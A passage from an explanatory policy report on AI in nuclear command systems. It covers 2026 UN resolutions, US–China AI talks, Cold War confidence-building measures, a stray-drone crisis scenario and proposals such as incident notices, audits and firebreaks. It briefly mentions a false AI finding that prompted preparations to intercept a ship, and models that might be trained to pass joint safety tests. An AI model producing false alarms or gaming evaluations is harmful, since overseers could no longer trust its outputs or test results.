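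A stronger reason, though RSIS doesn't report any of them giving it, is that the resolution goes further than their 2022 promise to keep human control of critical actions. It calls for human control of whole systems, some of which have filtered radar signals automatically since the 1950s. A government that accepted this could be accused of violating it with equipment it had used for decades. It would also be accepting that states without nuclear weapons have some say over its command system. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-armed states wanted to guard against such expectations even though the resolution isn't binding.

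Russia argued that the Assembly should not take up the subject until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. This argument would be more convincing if Russia had proposed such a discussion, but it is about where to negotiate and is not a rejection of human control. China abstained, though it gave reasons similar to those of the three Western states.

Pakistan made the most substantial criticism, saying that the resolution missed risks outside nuclear command systems and overlooked differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose about them. The first point is right, because AI is spreading faster in conventional intelligence and targeting than in nuclear command. The second may also reflect a worry that openness would help an enemy find Pakistan's small arsenal.

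On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. Russia, Israel, North Korea and the United States opposed this resolution too, but France and the United Kingdom did not, which suggests that their earlier objections were specific to nuclear command. The US delegation, however, feared the broader text would lead towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier.

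### The AI dialogue between Beijing and Washington

President Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. Afterwards China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but gave no date. The following week, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* noted that Washington had not yet issued a similar statement, though Trump had talked about working together on AI safety standards.

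Washington confirmed part of it four months later. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would hold the two countries' first AI talks under Trump before Xi's visit to Washington. Xi arrived on 24 September. According to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), he told Trump that the two sides could work together against the misuse of AI and "continue" their AI dialogue, which implies that talks had already begun. The Business Times' headline on the visit, *‘Under human control’* (2026), described Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs.

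On 26 September the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. This is stronger evidence of a shared understanding than the May announcement because both sides made it. If the channel covers military software, China could use it to ask whether a threatening American move had begun with a computer error.

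The talks may not cover military software, however, because they grew mainly out of worry about the most capable commercial models. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute attributes part of the momentum before the May summit to Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model. Chinese officials feared that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and leave Chinese networks exposed. That fear gives China much more reason to want rules on cyberattacks and crisis communication than to discuss its early-warning system.

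### Nuclear talks without AI

Governments have mostly discussed nuclear weapons separately from AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry removed one of the few agreed frameworks in which the two countries could discuss changes in each other's forces, although the treaty placed no limits on AI and never applied to China.

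The NPT's members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May for the treaty's next review conference. There Christopher Yeaw, the American official responsible for arms control, said that his government had given Russia, China and the group of five recognised nuclear-weapon states "detailed proposals" on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. He did not list AI among the topics. Diplomatic sources told *Arms Control Today* that they could not confirm that the United States had delivered a written proposal. The proposals do little to create common knowledge if the states meant to receive them may not recognise them as an offer.

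Trump said he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi at the May summit and received "a very positive response", but the Chinese foreign minister's statement did not mention nuclear arms control. The two governments did agree to call their relationship one of "constructive strategic stability". Davenport explains that China's phrase concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance, which is broader than what nuclear specialists mean by strategic stability. Officials on the two sides could use the phrase for years without realizing that they meant different things by it.

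On 19 November 2026, Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries. The declaration they approved, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It doesn't mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) point out in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the declaration sets no date for the dialogue and contains no commitment to reduce arsenals. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions.

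Even so, the promise of a dialogue matters because China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The talks could also meet Russia's demand that nuclear-armed states discuss AI among themselves before the General Assembly does. But France and the United Kingdom, which made the broadest promise on human control, were not in Shenzhen.

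### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi also met separately in Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

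Unlike the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, Bessent's wording covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones, so it could apply to an AI-directed attack on missile launchers or warning satellites. But his "involved" is weaker than the statement's "control", and he did not explain what makes an operation major. He also spoke of decisions that AI "makes" with people involved, whereas the 2024 statement left the decision to people. His remarks are the most detailed public account of what the two presidents agreed, but it would be unwise to read too much into a few words from an interview.

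Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they publish a joint text there, Chinese and American generals will at least have the same wording to refer to.

People were already involved when American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship based on a false AI finding, so human involvement alone was not enough to stop the preparations.

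## Past agreements and current proposals for building shared understanding

Since 1963, nuclear-armed rivals have set up hotlines, launch notices and regular meetings so that each can explain activity the other might mistake for an attack. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures. The older ones did not involve AI, but they show what rivals have been willing to tell each other and which exchanges continued when relations worsened.

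### The 1963 hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between their leaders in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried typed text because officials feared that telephone calls would lead to hasty remarks and bad translations. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) examines its first use in a crisis, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan in June 1967. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days.

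On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the United States was sending aircraft to investigate, and Kosygin passed the news to Egypt. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the American planes were joining the war.

Soviet media had already repeated claims that American planes were fighting Egypt. Johnson suggested that Kosygin check the facts, since "you know where our carriers are". Soviet officials asked the crews of their ships in the Mediterranean, who reported that no American planes had taken part, and Soviet media stopped repeating the charge. This worked because the Soviet Union could check Johnson's claim without trusting him. But Kosygin didn't tell Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept refuting a charge that Soviet leaders knew was false.

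The hotline did not make the messages friendly or honest. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet leaders drafted their first message before the war began, to gain time for their Arab allies. On 10 June Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop fighting. The leaders also wrote to each other faster than their staff could inform them. A Soviet intelligence officer tried to find out over lunch how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention, but too late to affect the leaders' decisions.

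### Naval officers who kept meeting

In 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low near an American aircraft carrier off Norway. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972. It bans simulated attacks and other harassment, gives crews standard signals, and has senior naval officers meet every year to discuss complaints. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that the head of the American delegation told his team before the first meeting that "we are not on any intelligence missions".

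In the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of eight incidents in about two weeks and considered postponing that year's meeting. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that a Pentagon lawyer objected because the meeting was the place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, its navy harassed ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped, according to the admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet.

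Winkler reports that incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first ten years. Most of the testimony comes from American officers, and both fleets might have become more careful anyway. Still, some complaints led to a change of behaviour, which is good evidence that the meetings helped. One American delegate thought the Soviet navy protected the agreement partly because it enjoyed the prestige of dealing directly with the US Navy.

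Moscow and Washington never agreed on how close their ships and aircraft could come to each other. Moscow wanted fixed distances, but Washington refused, and an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute describes the dispute as still unresolved 45 years later. In 2017, a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of an American destroyer.

China has been more willing to cancel such talks. It broke off annual talks on safety at sea in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them in April 2024, according to Defense News' *US restarts third set of military-to-military talks with China* (2024). Talks give little protection in a crisis if one side cancels them in protest.

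### Notices of missile launches

In 1983 a working group started by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would watch day and night for events that could lead to a nuclear incident. The senators also wanted the centres to host talks on nuclear doctrine (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*). The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up one centre in each capital. The centres have mostly exchanged the notices that treaties require, but they can also carry urgent explanations. On 11 September 2001, as American forces went on higher alert, the Washington centre told Moscow that the move was "not directed at Russia".

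The number of messages has fallen sharply. TIME reported in 2023 that Russia had been sending more than 1,000 a year, mostly under New START. After Russia suspended the treaty, American officials expected the total to drop below a tenth of its 2019 level.

The United States and Russia still notify each other of long-range ballistic missile tests under a 1988 agreement, which requires at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area. In March 2026, a month after New START expired, a Russian deputy foreign minister confirmed that the agreement was working, according to B92's *Moscow admits* (2026).

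Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that modest, clearly defined launch-notice agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. Launch notices require little from either side, and each can check the other's by watching the launch. China has had such an agreement with Russia since 2009 but has resisted one with the United States, partly because it fears helping American intelligence. China notified Washington of a missile test in 2024, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) cites reports that it gave little notice of a submarine missile test on 6 July 2026.

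### The warning centre that never opened

In 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share data on missile launches. Russia's warning system had gaps, and a false alarm in Moscow would have endangered Americans too. Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* describes how talks on the details stopped in 1999 when Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. That December, 18 Russian officers nevertheless came to Colorado to monitor missile launches with American colleagues, in case computers failed at the start of 2000. The arrangement lasted less than four weeks, and both sides reportedly found it congenial.

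A permanent centre was much harder to establish. In June 2000 Clinton and President Putin agreed to build one in Moscow, where each country would report the time, place, direction and estimated impact area of launches that its sensors detected. Neither would share raw sensor data or say how uncertain its figures were. Steinbruner thought such limited data would help in normal times but might cause suspicion in a confrontation. But the United States wanted to protect the secrets of its better sensors.

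The two governments then argued over whether the United States should pay Russian taxes on its equipment and accept liability for the construction, a Pentagon official told a seminar covered by Fox News. The Bush administration, which took office in 2001, was more interested in missile defence, and the building was abandoned.

An exchange about AI warnings would face the same conflict between secrecy and reassurance. If one government told another that its software had detected no sign of an attack, the second would need to know how often the software was wrong before relying on the message.

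### Unofficial talks

Scientists sometimes discussed subjects that their governments were not ready to negotiate. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War. In the 1960s American participants tried to persuade Soviet colleagues that defences against missiles would lead each side to build more missiles. The 1972 treaty limiting such defences followed the same logic. Pugwash deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because American officials had also made the argument and both governments wanted to save money.

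Unofficial groups can also try out inspection methods. In 1989, American and Soviet scientists measured the radiation from a nuclear warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. Their measurements showed that inspectors could detect a warhead without opening the missile.

Similar dialogues continue. *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (Sokov and Shah, 2025) credits meetings of Americans with Russians and Chinese. In July 2026, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear specialists met near Rome and urged governments not to bring AI recklessly into nuclear operations. One panel included Tong Zhao and OpenAI's Jason Pruet. Such meetings let people from AI companies and nuclear policy correct each other's mistakes, but participants can't commit their governments to anything.

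### Nine proposals for AI

The proposals differ in how much they would reveal and how easily a rival could check them.

| Proposal | Who would learn what | How a rival could check | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definitions and lists of AI failures | Each government: which faults worry the other | Compare the list with public research | Talks could drag on for years |
| Joint crisis scenarios | Participants: how the other side judges a warning | Watch the other team | Players can hide their real procedures |
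| Shared tests of models | Everyone: how public models answer nuclear questions | Repeat the tests | Military versions may behave differently |
| Notices of AI incidents | A rival: what went wrong and what the sender is doing | Use its own sensors | The notice may be a lie |
| National fail-safe reviews | The state's own leaders: hidden faults | Hardly at all | The findings stay secret |
| Risk assessment before AI enters NC3 | Military buyers: how a tool fails | Read the standard, if published | The armed forces judge their own tools |
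| Independent audits | Leaders and legislators: an outsider's verdict | Judge how independent the auditors are | Few people have the clearance and the skills |
| Automatic stops ("firebreaks") | A rival: which actions software can't take | Watch a demonstration | A stop might block a valid order |
| Longer decision times | A rival: that weapons can't launch quickly | Look for warheads in storage | Stored weapons may not survive an attack |

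*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that nuclear-armed states first name the features of AI systems that they find destabilising, then work out how each could cause harm in different parts of nuclear command. One such feature might be the use of a single program for both satellite and radar data.

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states showed that governments can agree on definitions when they published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015. "Human control" would be harder to define, because a precise definition might rule out systems that some of them want.

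A joint crisis scenario would test whether two countries use agreed terms in the same way. Officers from both could work through a false alarm between fictional states, with invented sensors and software. They might disguise how they would really respond, but their questions would still show what information they thought they needed. Retired officers could try the exercise first, since their governments could disown the results.

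American and Chinese researchers could test models together by writing scenarios jointly and running them on public models from both countries. They could also repeat Touchent's comparison of reasoning in English and Japanese, this time with Chinese. The results would show weaknesses that any buyer of these models should expect. But they would be weak evidence of how a military version trained on secret data would behave, and developers might train models to pass the test.

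Incident notices build most directly on past agreements. China and the United States have already announced a channel for them, and Su and colleagues think a hotline for AI-related operations could be especially useful between India and Pakistan. A wider arrangement looks distant, because an American proposal for crisis communication among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had not gained consensus by May 2026. Participating states would need to agree beforehand on what a notice should contain.

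### A stray drone

Suppose that during a tense week, state A's unarmed reconnaissance drone loses its radio link. Its navigation software mistakes one coastline for another and steers the drone towards state B's missile-warning radar, 60 kilometres away. At 180 kilometres an hour, the drone will arrive in 20 minutes.

| Minute | Without a prior understanding | With one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A's operator loses contact and doesn't know that the drone has turned | The same |
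| 4 | B detects the drone but can't tell whether it is armed or whether others will follow | The same |
| 6 | A's staff try to restore the link and argue about whether to tell B | A's duty officer sends the drone's type and last position, and says that it is unarmed |
| 9 | B's commanders wonder whether A wants to blind the radar before a missile attack | B asks whether A can stop the drone, whether other aircraft are nearby and whether A objects to B shooting it down |
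| 12 | B raises its alert level, and A detects this without knowing why | A replies that it can't stop the drone, is turning its other aircraft back and doesn't object |
| 15 | B shoots down the drone, and A wonders whether a wider attack has begun | B sees the other aircraft leaving, shoots down the drone and tells A |

A's messages contain nothing about how its software works. In those 15 minutes, B mainly needs to know whether the drone is armed, whether it is alone and whether anyone can stop it. The software matters more afterwards, when B could examine the wreckage and A could share the drone's flight log. A may not know where its own drone is going, so its duty officer needs permission to report before the facts are clear.

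A could also send these messages to disguise an attack. Suppose B thinks there is a 5% chance that the flight is deliberate. It expects an honest state to send the notice and turn its aircraft back 90% of the time, and an attacker to do so 10% of the time. B should then lower its estimate to about 0.6% if A does both, and raise it to about 32% if A does neither. An understanding therefore makes silence more alarming, even if A is silent only because a cable has failed. To guard against such failures, the Washington risk reduction centre has two back-up sites and links to Moscow by both satellite and undersea cable.

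Some states already have part of this shared understanding. A 1971 agreement requires the United States and Russia to notify each other immediately of interference with their missile-warning systems. Alberque and colleagues list similar agreements on nuclear accidents between Russia and France, Russia and the United Kingdom, and India and Pakistan, but none between China and the United States.

### Checking software

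Satellites can't show what software a rival is running, and inspectors would also struggle to find out. Staff can replace a program in minutes, and two computers that look identical may be running different software. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted missiles and warheads, but they did not examine command software.

Inspectors could record a program's digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the whole program and changes if anyone alters any part of it. On a later visit, they could use the fingerprint to confirm that the computer still held the same program. It wouldn't show whether the program was safe, or whether a computer in another building was running something else.

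Surprise visits would also catch fewer violations than they do with weapons. Suppose that 5 of a state's 50 command sites contain a forbidden machine. Inspectors who visited 5 sites at random would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one. If the violation were a program that staff could erase while the inspectors waited at the gate, the chance would be close to zero.

Physical arrangements are easier to check. Inspectors could see whether a launch console needs two people to turn keys at the same time, or whether a cable connects the planning computers to the transmitter that sends launch orders. But each inspection would cover only one site on one day, and a state would have to let a rival's officers into some of its most secret rooms.

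### Measures worth taking alone

A government can look for faults in its own nuclear systems without first verifying its rival's promises. Fail-safe reviews are comprehensive, independent checks for anything that could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams, calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that cover AI. Williams points out that past reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, assumptions that are less reliable when systems use AI.

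In addition to fail-safe reviews of the whole system, risk assessments of individual AI tools could keep bad ones from being added to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that the Pentagon and other agencies test each tool in three ways. They would measure how often it fabricates information, using data similar to what it would handle in service. They would watch people use it while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also have specialists stage attacks on the tool and its operators.

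Testing tired operators would fill a gap left by the experiments on trust in AI. But the proposal sets no error rate at which officials should reject a tool. It would also have Strategic Command help run the assessments, even though the command would use many of the tools.

Independent auditors could correct for this, much as the GAO examined NORAD's computers from outside the Pentagon. Auditors of AI would need access to the model, its users and the test results. A rival would have little reason to believe a favourable verdict from another government's auditors, but the audit would still be worth doing if it found a fault that could start a war.

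Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would prevent AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Without waiting for talks, State A could install one in its drones by programming them to turn away from any known warning radar. An enemy could try to defeat this by feeding a drone a false position. Inside nuclear command, a barrier might block a launch message that no person had entered. Engineers would have to show that it never blocked a genuine order, or commanders would bypass it.

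Kimball also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give staff more time to find software errors. Rivals could confirm some physical steps, such as storing warheads away from their missiles. Opponents reply that a surprise attack might destroy the stored warheads, and that putting them back on missiles in a crisis would look like preparation for war. Both objections are weaker for a state with nuclear-armed submarines at sea. Its leader could also decide never to launch on warning alone. Rivals couldn't verify that decision, but it would protect everyone from a launch based on a false alarm.

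### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that openness favours the less honest side. A government that describes its safeguards lets a rival study them and may get nothing true in return. The Soviet message of 5 June 1967, if Simon and Simon are right, shows that a state can use a crisis channel to deceive. China objects to launch notices on similar grounds, but sees the United States as the side that would benefit.

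The sceptics are right that states should keep technical details secret. They are also right that a state shouldn't lower its guard just because a rival promises that no AI ranks its strike options, since nobody can check the promise.

Their case is weaker against notices like those in the drone example, which describe an event that the rival can already see. The United States and Russia have exchanged launch notices for 38 years, through the Soviet collapse and the war in Ukraine, and both still think the benefit outweighs whatever the other's intelligence services learn from them. Refusing to talk also does not prevent deception, because a state can still mislead its rival with decoys or public statements.

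A more practical worry is that nobody will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A message between duty officers would be less likely to go unanswered, provided their governments let them reply without first asking a minister.
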